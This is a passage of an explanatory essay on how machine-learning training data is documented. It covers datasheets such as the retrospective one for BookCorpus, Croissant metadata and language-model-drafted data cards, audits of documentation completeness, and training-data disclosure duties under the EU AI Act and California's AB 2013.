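A company can keep good internal records and publish almost none of them. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes the training data in a few sentences, listing the sources as the public internet, material obtained through partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists broad types of material, such as web documents, code, images, audio and video, and mentions data on human preferences. It doesn't state how many people supplied those preferences, where they lived or which languages they spoke, all of which a Data Card would include.

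Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, is slightly more informative about data workers. It lists labelling services and paid contractors among the data sources, and says Anthropic uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. It gives no pay rates, so readers can't tell what the company considers fair.

Developers have commercial reasons for this brevity, since a detailed list of sources could help competitors and people considering a lawsuit. European Union law now requires a public summary of training data, but a summary can leave out a great deal. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, disclosed much more about Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that it assembled for its OLMo language models. It published both a datasheet and the text itself, so outsiders can check many of the datasheet's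 answers.

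## Documentation written by outsiders or by software

Ai2 released Dolma's text along with its datasheet, so outsiders can compare the two. BookCorpus, an older collection of free e-books, had no datasheet. Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered the books from Smashwords, a site for self-published authors, and described them in one short paragraph and six statistics. Google and OpenAI later trained BERT and GPT models on the collection. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) answered the datasheet questions for BookCorpus, although neither had helped make it.

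The term "documentation debt" comes from a paper by Bender, Gebru and others, and means the undone work of describing training data that many people already use. This work tends to grow the longer it is put off. The creators of BookCorpus could have noted the collection dates in a minute, but by 2021 an outsider could no longer find them. Some of the work can never be done, because people forget what they did or never wrote down why.

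### Reconstructing BookCorpus

By 2021 BookCorpus's creators no longer offered it for download. Bandy and Vincent obtained the original files from the creators' website through a security flaw, which they reported. They counted 984,846,357 words and 74,004,228 sentences, exactly the published figures. A second set of files, with one book in each, was about 170 million words shorter. Some of those files were empty, but this didn't explain the whole difference. Bandy and Vincent also couldn't tell whether Google and OpenAI had used this version.

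For comparison, they used BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 imitation of the dataset, and collected basic details of 411,826 books listed on Smashwords in April 2021. They didn't collect the text of those books because buying the ones that weren't free would have cost over $1 million.

The creators reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, including six that appeared five times. The duplicates have identical file names, so they must be in different folders, and each folder holds one genre. The creators therefore probably downloaded each genre separately and counted a book again whenever Smashwords listed it under another genre.

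Romance makes up 26.1 per cent of BookCorpus, compared with 16.0 per cent of the Smashwords listings and 18.0 per cent of BookCorpusOpen. Bandy and Vincent conclude that BookCorpus has too much romance, and they are probably right, but their comparison also reflects seven years of changes at Smashwords. The "Vampires" category accounts for 5.4 per cent of BookCorpus and none of the 2021 listings. A site with 400,000 books almost certainly still had vampire novels, so it is more likely that Smashwords had dropped the category.

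Many of the books in BookCorpus contain notices that forbid copying. One sentence forbidding redistribution appears 111 times and a similar one 109 times. An instruction to buy the book, addressed to readers who haven't, appears 788 times. Bandy and Vincent conclude that BookCorpus's creators violated the restrictions on many books by distributing the dataset, though they leave the details to copyright experts. They also matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 were no longer free.

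The datasheet also has errors. Another answer gives the number of books that are no longer free as 438, with the same total price. The estimated number of contributing authors is 3,490, but the calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The correct number of books gives an estimate of about 3,210. Neither mistake affects the main findings.

Bandy and Vincent answered "Unknown" to the questions about who collected the books, how the collectors were paid, when they did the work, and whether they kept the raw files. They answered "Likely no" to the question about ethical review because the original paper doesn't mention one. That is a reasonable guess, but researchers sometimes get approval and don't report it. Bandy and Vincent contacted the dataset's creators about the security flaw, but none of the datasheet's answers comes from the creators.

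Being outsiders also had advantages. People with no stake in a dataset have less reason to overlook its faults, and the creators had published a count of 11,038 books without mentioning the duplicates. Bandy and Vincent also added their own questions, including who wrote the books and why. One Smashwords author had told *The Guardian* that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

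### Croissant and the NeurIPS rules

A simple program could have found most of the duplicates in BookCorpus, and software now writes part of the documentation for many datasets. The usual format is Croissant, which Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, based on Schema.org, a vocabulary that helps search engines interpret web pages. A Croissant file accompanies the dataset and doesn't change the data. It has four layers:

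- general facts, such as the dataset's name and licence
- the files it contains
- how the contents of those files fit together
- what the contents mean for machine learning, such as which items are for training and which for testing

The third layer of the Croissant file for PASS, a collection of photographs, links each photograph to a row in a separate table, so a program can load the photograph together with the latitude and longitude where it was taken.

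An extension called Croissant-RAI, for "responsible AI", adds fields on subjects that datasheets and Data Cards cover. Fields for the 200 tweets might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry | Usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | 200 tweets labelled for hatefulness | Whoever uploads the dataset |
| `license` | CC BY 4.0 | Whoever uploads the dataset |
| `encodingFormat` | text/csv | Software |
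| `dataType` (for the column of labels) | Text | Software |
| `rai:annotatorDemographics` | 60 people in the United Kingdom, aged 18 or over | The dataset creator |
| `rai:dataLimitations` | Annotators may have mistaken dialect for abuse | The dataset creator |

The dataset hosts Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate Croissant files automatically. More than 700,000 datasets now have one, according to *CroissantMiner*, but the sites fill in only the core fields and leave the RAI fields to the creator.

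NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has required a Croissant file with dataset submissions since 2025. In the first year, 11.9 per cent of initial submissions lacked a licence in the file and 4.9 per cent lacked a description, according to NeurIPS's own review. Few authors filled in the RAI fields, which were still optional.

NeurIPS made a minimum set of RAI fields compulsory in 2026 (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Authors must describe the dataset's limitations, biases, sensitive information, suitable uses and social impact, and explain how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data. NeurIPS warns that it may reject papers without this information. The labelling entry should include the instructions annotators received and, where available, how much they agreed, but the minimum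 set doesn't cover their pay.

The rule will certainly produce more complete files, because a validator can detect empty fields. But it can't detect evasive answers, so whether the documentation improves depends on the reviewers.

### What software can read from the files

Hospitals and companies often cannot upload their datasets to these sites. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes the core fields on the owner's computer. The program took 13 seconds to do this for MIMIC-IV, the successor to the intensive-care dataset in the Healthsheet trial. When the team tried it on 25 datasets submitted to NeurIPS in 2025, it produced a valid file for 24 of them. The data type it gave for each field, such as text or a number, matched the submitted file 97.9 per cent of the time.

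The program takes every entry either from the data files or from what a person typed in. It also computes a checksum for each file, a value that is the same for identical files. A list of these checksums would have exposed nearly all the duplicates in BookCorpus.

Data files rarely record how their contents were produced. Software can detect that a hospital table has a text column called "ethnicity" and count the rows, but it can't determine who assigned the categories.

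### What language models can find in a paper

Dataset creators sometimes explain such things in a paper, where a language model can look for them. In *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) tried this on 12 journal articles about scientific datasets. They first described each dataset by hand under 23 headings. Their program then searched each article for relevant passages and told a language model to answer from those passages alone.

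Giner-Miguelez and colleagues judged 81 per cent of the answers from GPT-3.5 correct, and 69 per cent of those from Flan-UL2. An answer also counted as correct if it rightly reported that the article lacked the information. GPT-3.5 got only one of the 12 licences right, partly because it confused the datasets' licences with the articles' own. Both models are now obsolete, but a careless human reader could also confuse the two licences.

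Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *MetaGAI*, with 2,541 cases. Each case had a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset. Language models wrote a reference card from all three sources, and ten models then tried to write the card from the paper alone. The best of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, filled in 70 per cent of the fields that had an entry in the reference data cards and 79 per cent of those in the reference model cards. All ten wrote worse data cards than model cards, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to papers often treating the dataset as a side issue.

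Because language models wrote the reference cards, a "missing" field may be one that the reference card should have left empty. Two of the ten tested models had helped to make the reference cards. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had selected the passages the cards were based on, which may explain part of its lead. People checked samples of the work, and two raters gave 100 of the reference cards an average of about 4.1 out of 5. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their answers are right. When three models drafted the same card, their entries on ethical considerations were very similar, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject.

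*CroissantMiner* is better evidence on datasets because people checked its reference answers. A language model drafted answers for 30 Croissant fields from each of 102 papers, and 22 volunteers checked the drafts against the papers. At least three people checked each answer. The researchers then tested 24 systems on 88 of the papers. An invented answer scored zero, and a field that the system rightly left empty didn't count toward the score. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, averaged 0.709 out of 1 and cost about 13 cents per paper. Systems that split the work into several steps did worse and left more fields empty even though the papers documented them.

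| Field | Papers that document it | Claude Sonnet 4.6's score |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 0.98 |
| Collection method | 100% | 0.94 |
| Known limitations | 95% | 0.87 |
| Labels per item | 57% | 0.55 |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 0.73 |
| Licence | 24% | 0.42 |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 0.25 |

The model did best on subjects that nearly every paper discusses. Facts about annotation were harder to extract, and many papers omitted them. The last two scores are the least certain because few test papers had anything to extract for them.

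When volunteers found fault with a draft answer, they most often said it was incomplete (43 per cent of complaints) or belonged in a different field (19.5 per cent). Only 9.7 per cent of complaints were about invented content. But the systems tended to write something even when the paper didn't contain the answer. This matters most for fields such as bias and social impact, where a plausible sentence is easy to produce.

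### What nobody wrote down

Newer models will probably extract more from the same papers, but they still won't find information that nobody recorded, such as a pay rate or which other datasets the creators considered and rejected. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* found that the quality of model cards also varied greatly with the available material, especially whether there was a paper.

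The reason creators give for a decision may be incomplete. The BookCorpus creators wrote that they had left out books under 20,000 words because short stories might be "noisier". Bandy and Vincent noticed that Smashwords had a built-in filter for books over 20,000 words, and suspect that the cut-off came from there. Both explanations could be true. A program summarising the original paper would repeat the stated reason, and only the creators could say how much the filter's convenience influenced them.

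Annotators' complaints are even less likely to appear in a paper, because the requester writes it. A worker's objection to an unclear instruction may survive in an email or a platform's messages, or the worker may only have mentioned it to a colleague. A language model could easily summarise thousands of such comments, but usually there is no record of them or no permission to use it.

In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) describe a program that searches the paper and the dataset's web page, then fills any fields still empty with material from the cards of similar datasets. This could make the documentation worse. Borrowing a general description of a file format may be harmless, but borrowing facts about people is a bad idea. If the annotators of five similar tweet collections were paid $15 an hour, that wouldn't be evidence of what the sixth collection's annotators were paid.

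Crowdsourced datasets would be especially exposed to this. Among 6,481 data cards, Zhang and colleagues found that those for datasets with crowdsourced annotation were generally less complete (a correlation of −0.384). They suggest that such projects are harder to coordinate and lack central oversight. The program would have more gaps to fill where the creator did not know the annotators, and it would fill them with details of other workers' circumstances.

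### A draft or an empty form?

Gebru and colleagues object that automation lets creators avoid reflecting, but a blank form doesn't prompt much reflection either. Most authors at NeurIPS in 2025 skipped the responsible AI (RAI) fields. An automated draft would at least have given them something to correct and saved them the copying.

The *CroissantMiner* team proposes that its system draft all 30 fields from the manuscript and point the authors to the fields that models most often get wrong. This is sensible, provided that authors correct the draft.

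One of the team's own checks suggests that the reviewed answers favored whichever model had written the draft. The volunteers had been reviewing drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the team had ten papers reviewed again, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. Measured against the new reference answers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Part of the difference may be harmless, since a question about a dataset's limitations can have several good answers. Even so, these were experienced reviewers who knew that a machine had written the drafts and had the papers to check them against, and a tired author facing a deadline is unlikely to be more critical.

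These drafts also come too late to prompt the reflection that Gebru and colleagues want before collection starts. The software works from a paper about the dataset, which is written after the creators have chosen the data and paid the annotators.

It is too late for that with old datasets like BookCorpus, and a draft that saves an outsider a week of searching is clearly useful, as long as it shows where each answer came from.

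For new datasets, software can fill in the file sizes and formats, and copy the description of the collection method from the paper for the creator to check. Creators should write their own answers about possible harms and unsuitable uses before they see a draft. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* already asks authors to name the tasks their dataset was not designed for. When the paper doesn't contain an answer, the most useful draft is an empty field with a specific question, such as "What did you pay the annotators?"

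## Audits of what gets documented

Empty fields are easy to count, and several research teams have counted them across hundreds or thousands of datasets and papers. These audits show how common gaps like those in BookCorpus and MIMIC-III are, which can't be judged from single cases. The audits mostly measure whether an answer exists, and very few studies have tested whether anyone acts on it.

### One hundred popular datasets

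In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) scored the documentation of 25 popular datasets from each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository. They read only each dataset's download page, so a dataset could score low even if its creators had documented it fully in a paper.

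The Documentation Test Sheet is a list of 39 short fields used to score each dataset's page. Most of the fields come from the general datasheet, with additions from the data statement and the Dataset Nutrition Label. The six groups of fields are motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses and maintenance. A field gets 1 if the page has the information, 0 if it doesn't, and NA if the field doesn't apply. The dataset's score is the average of the ones and zeros. Five fields apply only to data about people, so a table of car prices has 34 applicable fields, and a page that covers 17 of them scores 50 per cent.

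Very few of the 100 datasets scored more than that. The uses group was the most complete, followed by motivation, while collection and processing were the least complete. This table gives the percentage of datasets with information on some of the fields:

| Field | All | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has been used for | 95 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
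| Number of items | 90 | 92 | 72 | 100 | 96 |
| Licence and terms of use | 79 | 48 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| How the data were collected | 53 | 52 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| Missing values | 50 | 0 | 12 | 100 | 88 |
| Who processed or labelled the data, and their pay | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Unsuitable uses | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group averages can mislead. The Uses group scored well largely because nearly every page lists tasks the dataset has already been used for, but only two of the 100 pages name an unsuitable use. The Composition group scored lower partly because it includes three items from the Nutrition Label, such as plots of pairs of variables, that none of the pages had. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two came with any information on consent.

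Much of the variation between repositories comes from the sites themselves. Every OpenML page covers missing values and no Hugging Face page does, most likely because OpenML has a place for them. A repository can therefore improve documentation quickly by adding a field, though the answers may be very short. Rondina and colleagues attribute Hugging Face's 44 per cent for processing and labelling to tags that give some indication of who the workers were. The field is also supposed to cover pay, so a dataset could apparently score 1 without mentioning it.

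The results are older than the date on the preprint suggests. The paper came out at a conference in 2023, and Hugging Face had grown almost tenfold since the team collected its data. Choosing popular datasets also favours old ones, and none of the 50 from OpenML and UCI had been updated since the start of 2021.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied every dataset on one repository, Hugging Face. Of the 24,065 datasets there on 16 March 2023, 14,011 had a dataset card, the site's standard description page, but 6,578 of those cards were empty. That left 7,433 datasets, or 30.9 per cent of the total, with any text on their card.

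Datasets with cards accounted for 95 per cent of all downloads, even though most datasets have no card. This doesn't prove that cards attract users, since creators of popular datasets also have more reason to write one when more people will ask them questions.

Hugging Face's template for dataset cards has five main sections. Yang and colleagues used a program to find each section's heading and check for text under it. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 had all five sections, compared with 7.9 per cent of datasets with cards that nobody had downloaded.

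Even the popular cards say little about social impact, biases and limitations. The section for these subjects, "Considerations for Using the Data", makes up 2.1 per cent of the text in the top 100 cards, compared with 36.2 per cent for the general description and 33.6 per cent for the data's structure. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives about 2 per cent as the share of cards that contain the section, but 86 of the top 100 have it.

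Five people also gave 150 randomly chosen cards scores out of 5. The cards averaged 2.92 for describing the dataset, 1.21 for explaining how the creators had processed it and 1.14 for guidance on using it. Rondina and colleagues, who used a different method and looked at four sites, also found that processing was poorly documented, which makes the finding more convincing.

It is harder to tell who wrote the cards. The template ends with a line thanking whoever added the dataset to the site, which suggests that the person who added it is often not its creator. Some cards may therefore be closer to retrospective datasheets.

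### 2,667 annotation tasks

The repository audits contain little about annotators. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, looked for that information in 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025 at conferences and in one journal connected with the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The papers describe 2,667 annotation tasks, each with its own annotators, instructions and data. People labelled data for a dataset or similar resource in 1,102 of the tasks and judged a model's output in 1,423. The tasks that involved judging output were less well documented.

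Each task gets a score:

score = attributes reported ÷ attributes that apply

Ten of the 21 possible attributes, including recruitment, training, language proficiency and compensation, apply to every task. Five more, such as age and political orientation, apply only when the subject is subjective or social. The other six can be omitted when they are irrelevant or repeat other information.

Suppose 60 crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets as hateful or not, with one worker per tweet. The ten general attributes and the five on background apply, as do the number of workers per tweet and the screening of crowdworkers, which makes 17. With one label per tweet, there is no agreement to measure and no dispute to settle, so three attributes drop out. The last, the number of tweets per worker, drops out because readers can work it out from the other figures. If the paper reports the recruitment method,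 the number of workers, the number of tweets, the number of workers per tweet, the workers' ages and the fact that they were paid, its score is

6 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.35.

Releasing the guidelines and describing the training would raise the score to 8 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.47. Adding that the workers earned $12 an hour would not change it, because the rate counts as a detail of compensation.

In the real papers, 90.4 per cent of tasks had information on how annotators were recruited and 86.5 per cent on their expertise. Far fewer had released guidelines (34.1 per cent) or information on annotators' language proficiency (24.0 per cent) or training (18.7 per cent). Someone choosing data for a tweet filter could usually learn that crowdworkers had labelled it, but not whether those workers were fluent in the language or had been trained.

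Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. The word "students" is enough to count as information on recruitment, while guidelines count only if someone could repeat the annotation from them. The figure for expertise is also too high, because it includes 1,061 tasks that supposedly needed no specialist knowledge, whether or not the paper described the annotators' expertise. Only 1,245 tasks, or 47 per cent, have an actual level of expertise on record.

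Papers also mention pay more often than they give useful details about it. For 56 per cent of tasks, the paper indicates whether the annotators were paid, but it gives an amount for only 28 per cent.

### The 2022 checklist

In 2022, ACL conferences introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. Reporting was better afterwards on most subjects:

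| Information given | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Specific payment | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |

It would be easy to credit the checklist with doubling the share of tasks with released guidelines. But reporting was already improving, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an interrupted time-series test, which compares the scores after a change with a continuation of the earlier trend. The model is

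score = a + b × time + c × after + d × (time × after),

where "after" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. The trend before the checklist is b. If time is counted from 2022, c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the trend.

For example, suppose the average score rose by 0.03 a year, from 0.40 in 2018 to 0.49 in 2021. Continuing that trend would give 0.52 in 2022. If the actual score was 0.53, the jump above the trend would be only 0.01, even though the score rose by 0.04 that year.

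The actual scores rose steadily until 2021, jumped modestly in 2022 and then rose more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

This doesn't establish that the checklist failed, because there was no comparison group of similar conferences without one. ACL's checklist was based on one that NeurIPS introduced in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits a year early. ACL conferences were also moving to a shared peer-review system around the same time, and they didn't all adopt the checklist on the same date.

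The predicted trend is also uncertain, because it rests on four years of data and assumes that scores would have kept rising in a straight line. They can't do that forever, since the maximum is 1, and the easiest improvements probably come first. Without the checklist, progress might have slowed even more.

The team found that a change in the mix of tasks can't explain all of the slowdown. After 2022, many more papers had people judge the output of models, and those tasks tend to be poorly documented. But scores also levelled off among tasks for creating datasets.

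Results for individual conferences are also hard to interpret. Scores at ACL's main conference and its North American one started lower than those at EMNLP, another large conference, and had almost caught up before all three levelled off. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have made reporting more uniform, but much of the catching up happened before the checklist existed.

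### How reliable are the counts?

The team found its papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk". Authors who mention annotation in an abstract may also describe it more fully, so the reporting rates could be too high for the field as a whole. To check, the team drew a random sample of 3,000 papers, of which 1,085 contained annotation tasks. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points and the largest was 18. The differences went in both directions, so the search didn't consistently raise or lower the reporting rates.

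A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the information from the papers. On a test set, it matched reference answers that people had agreed on after discussion 79.9 per cent of the time, about as often as two people working separately matched each other (79.2 per cent). It matched the reference much less often on recruitment (59.4 per cent) and expertise (53.1 per cent) than on training (87.5 per cent). The reporting rates for recruitment and expertise, the two highest, are therefore among the least certain, although some of the mismatches were about which kind of annotator a paper described, not whether it described any.

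An instruction to the model also inflates the result for education. The model had to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. Expert annotators worked on 855 tasks, and only 1,064 tasks in total count as reporting education. The apparent rise in reporting on education, from 22.2 to 47.0 per cent, may therefore mostly reflect greater use of experts.

None of these audits checks whether the answers are true. For example, ArtBench-10 would probably score 1 for licensing on the Documentation Test Sheet, even though the "Fair Use license" claimed for it does not exist. A datasheet that correctly lists the annotators' pay as unknown might score 0 for that field, though that answer is more useful to a reader than a false figure.

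Accurate answers can also be hard to use. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, read ten datasheets, chosen as good examples, for information that engineers need when specifying a system. They judged 88 per cent of the sentences relevant, but found a lot of repetition and uneven detail. The datasheet for a set of chest X-rays has 206 sentences and explains several times that radiologists labelled the test images. Peng and colleagues generally didn't count funders' names as relevant, though a reader looking for conflicts of interest would want them. Writers may not consider that readers need different things. The practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed often had difficulty putting the needs of dataset consumers first.

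### Do readers act on documentation?

The best evidence on datasheet readers is the laboratory study that Winecoff and Bogen summarised. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". The engineers received 171 photographs, of which 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes and then answered questions.

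Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. The difference is large, but the study was small. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would still have put at least seven of the 11 engineers who raised a problem in the datasheet group about 15 per cent of the time.

The datasheet may have affected when engineers noticed an ethical problem more than whether they noticed one. By the end of the interview, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had mentioned a problem, and so had 10 of the 11 who were given a datasheet. The remaining engineer hadn't read it. Noticing early is still valuable because people in an ordinary office are unlikely to be asked about ethics at the end of a meeting.

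The engineers' comments suggest how the datasheet helped. One skimmed it, joking that much of it was irrelevant, until they read that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said. Another was partly reassured that a datasheet existed, because it suggested that someone had already discussed the concerns. That engineer still read it critically, but a less careful reader might have accepted the reassurance without doing so.

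Boyd acknowledged in the datasheet that the source of the photographs was mostly white and male, and that the people in them hadn't necessarily consented. Few real datasets come with such admissions. None of the 100 pages that Rondina and colleagues read covered a dataset's potential impact on the people in it, the subject that made the first engineer uncomfortable.

The study also ended before anyone built anything, so we can't tell from the results whether the engineers with a datasheet would have rejected the photographs or collected better ones.

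Yang and colleagues used downloads to measure readers' behaviour, training a program to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card. When they deleted the instructions for using the dataset, the predicted downloads fell by 1.85 per cent. They call this the impact of the instructions, but they changed only the program's input, not the card that users saw.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes an intervention involving model cards, which document trained models rather than datasets. One author, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and subtracted the change among models that hadn't received a new card. The new cards were associated with a moderate rise in downloads.

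The prospect of more downloads may encourage creators to write documentation, but download counts are a poor measure of whether readers make better choices. A card that warns against an unsuitable use should reduce downloads among people who had that use in mind. A better test would offer all developers the same datasets, give datasheets to only half of the developers, and compare the systems the two groups built. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

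## Documentation duties in law and technical standards

Dataset creators face no penalty for leaving fields empty on a Hugging Face page, but some developers of AI systems now face penalties under two laws if they don't document their training data. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains three duties concerning training data, and California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of theirs. Both laws apply to whoever supplies the finished system or model, so someone who releases a labelled dataset and never trains anything with it doesn't have to document it under either.

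### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act's strictest data rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include programs that rank job applicants, mark exams or judge whether someone can repay a loan, as well as safety components of some products already covered by their own EU rules. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

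Article 10 covers data governance, meaning how the provider chooses, prepares and checks its data. The provider must consider where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, how the data were annotated and cleaned, and what they are supposed to measure. It must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to address them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

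Suppose a company trains a program to rank job applicants on 50,000 old applications that recruiters marked "invite" or "reject". These marks record the recruiters' decisions, which may not match who could have done the job. If the recruiters turned down most people with a career break, the program will learn to do the same. Writing "We haven't checked for this" in a datasheet would be honest and useful, but the company would be admitting a breach of Article 10 of the EU AI Act.

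The second duty is to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the contents and mentions datasheets by name. Where relevant, the datasheets describe the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods. The annex doesn't prescribe Gebru and colleagues' questions or any other form, so datasheets from two providers could differ widely.

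The public has no right to read this documentation. Providers keep it for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. For most of the listed uses, providers also assess their own compliance, so it is possible that no outsider will ever read a particular datasheet. Unlike ordinary readers, an authority can also demand access to the training data and compare it with the documentation, but it must keep trade secrets confidential.

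A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. Small companies face the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. Giving authorities misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

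These rules cover annotators' work but don't require anyone to consult the annotators or report what they earned. A provider could describe its labelling procedures by giving the number of labels per item and the rule for settling disagreements. The annotators' backgrounds might still be relevant under Article 10 if they could have biased the labels.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so it will be some time before anyone can judge whether compulsory datasheets are better than voluntary ones.

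### The public summary for general-purpose models

The third EU duty, in Article 53 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. They must keep confidential technical documentation for the authorities and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are mostly exempt from the documentation requirement but must still publish the summary.

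The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the types of training data, with sizes in broad ranges. The second lists the sources: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. In the third, providers explain how they respected copyright holders' objections to data mining and how they removed illegal content.

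How much detail a provider must give depends largely on its size. Providers must list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each, but small companies need only list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. No provider has to say which pages it took, so a novelist can find out that a model's developer scraped a bookselling site but not whether it copied a particular novel.

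Public datasets have a similar threshold. A provider names one only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used for the model, and describes the rest in general terms. BookCorpus, with about a billion words, would be 0.01 per cent of the total in a model trained on ten trillion words from public datasets, so the provider wouldn't have to name it. Labelled datasets are even less likely to reach the threshold, because people can annotate only a limited amount of data. A few thousand carefully labelled conversations may strongly affect how a chatbot answers, but they are a tiny fraction of the size of the scraped text.

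The template has no heading for annotators' recruitment, pay or instructions. A provider that commissioned people to write or rate answers could say so under the remaining sources, probably in a sentence.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not postpone these.

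### The twelve items in California's law

AB 2013 covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, so a filter that only sorts tweets falls outside it. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. The first deadline was 1 January 2026. Developers must post documentation on their own websites by then, and again before releasing a new system or substantially modifying an old one. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets that includes:

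1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
4. the types of labels or, for unlabelled data, the general characteristics
5. whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information
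9. any cleaning or other modification, and its purpose
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Systems whose only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to federal bodies. Small developers are not exempt, so a student who substantially modifies an open model and offers it to the public could have the same duty as OpenAI.

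The fourth item is the only one about labels, and it covers only their types. A developer that trained a chatbot on the 200 tweets would report that the tweets were labeled for hatefulness, but wouldn't have to say who labeled them or how often the labelers disagreed.

It is unclear how much detail the twelve items require. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators replaced an earlier requirement for a "description of each dataset" with the high-level summary because a developer's selection of datasets might itself be a secret. But the firm argues that a single summary of all the datasets may defeat the law's purpose. If a developer lists ten owners and ten datasets without matching them, readers can't tell who supplied what.

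The law has no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement, and reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to decide whether a missing summary is one violation or many, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of users.

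### What OpenAI and xAI posted

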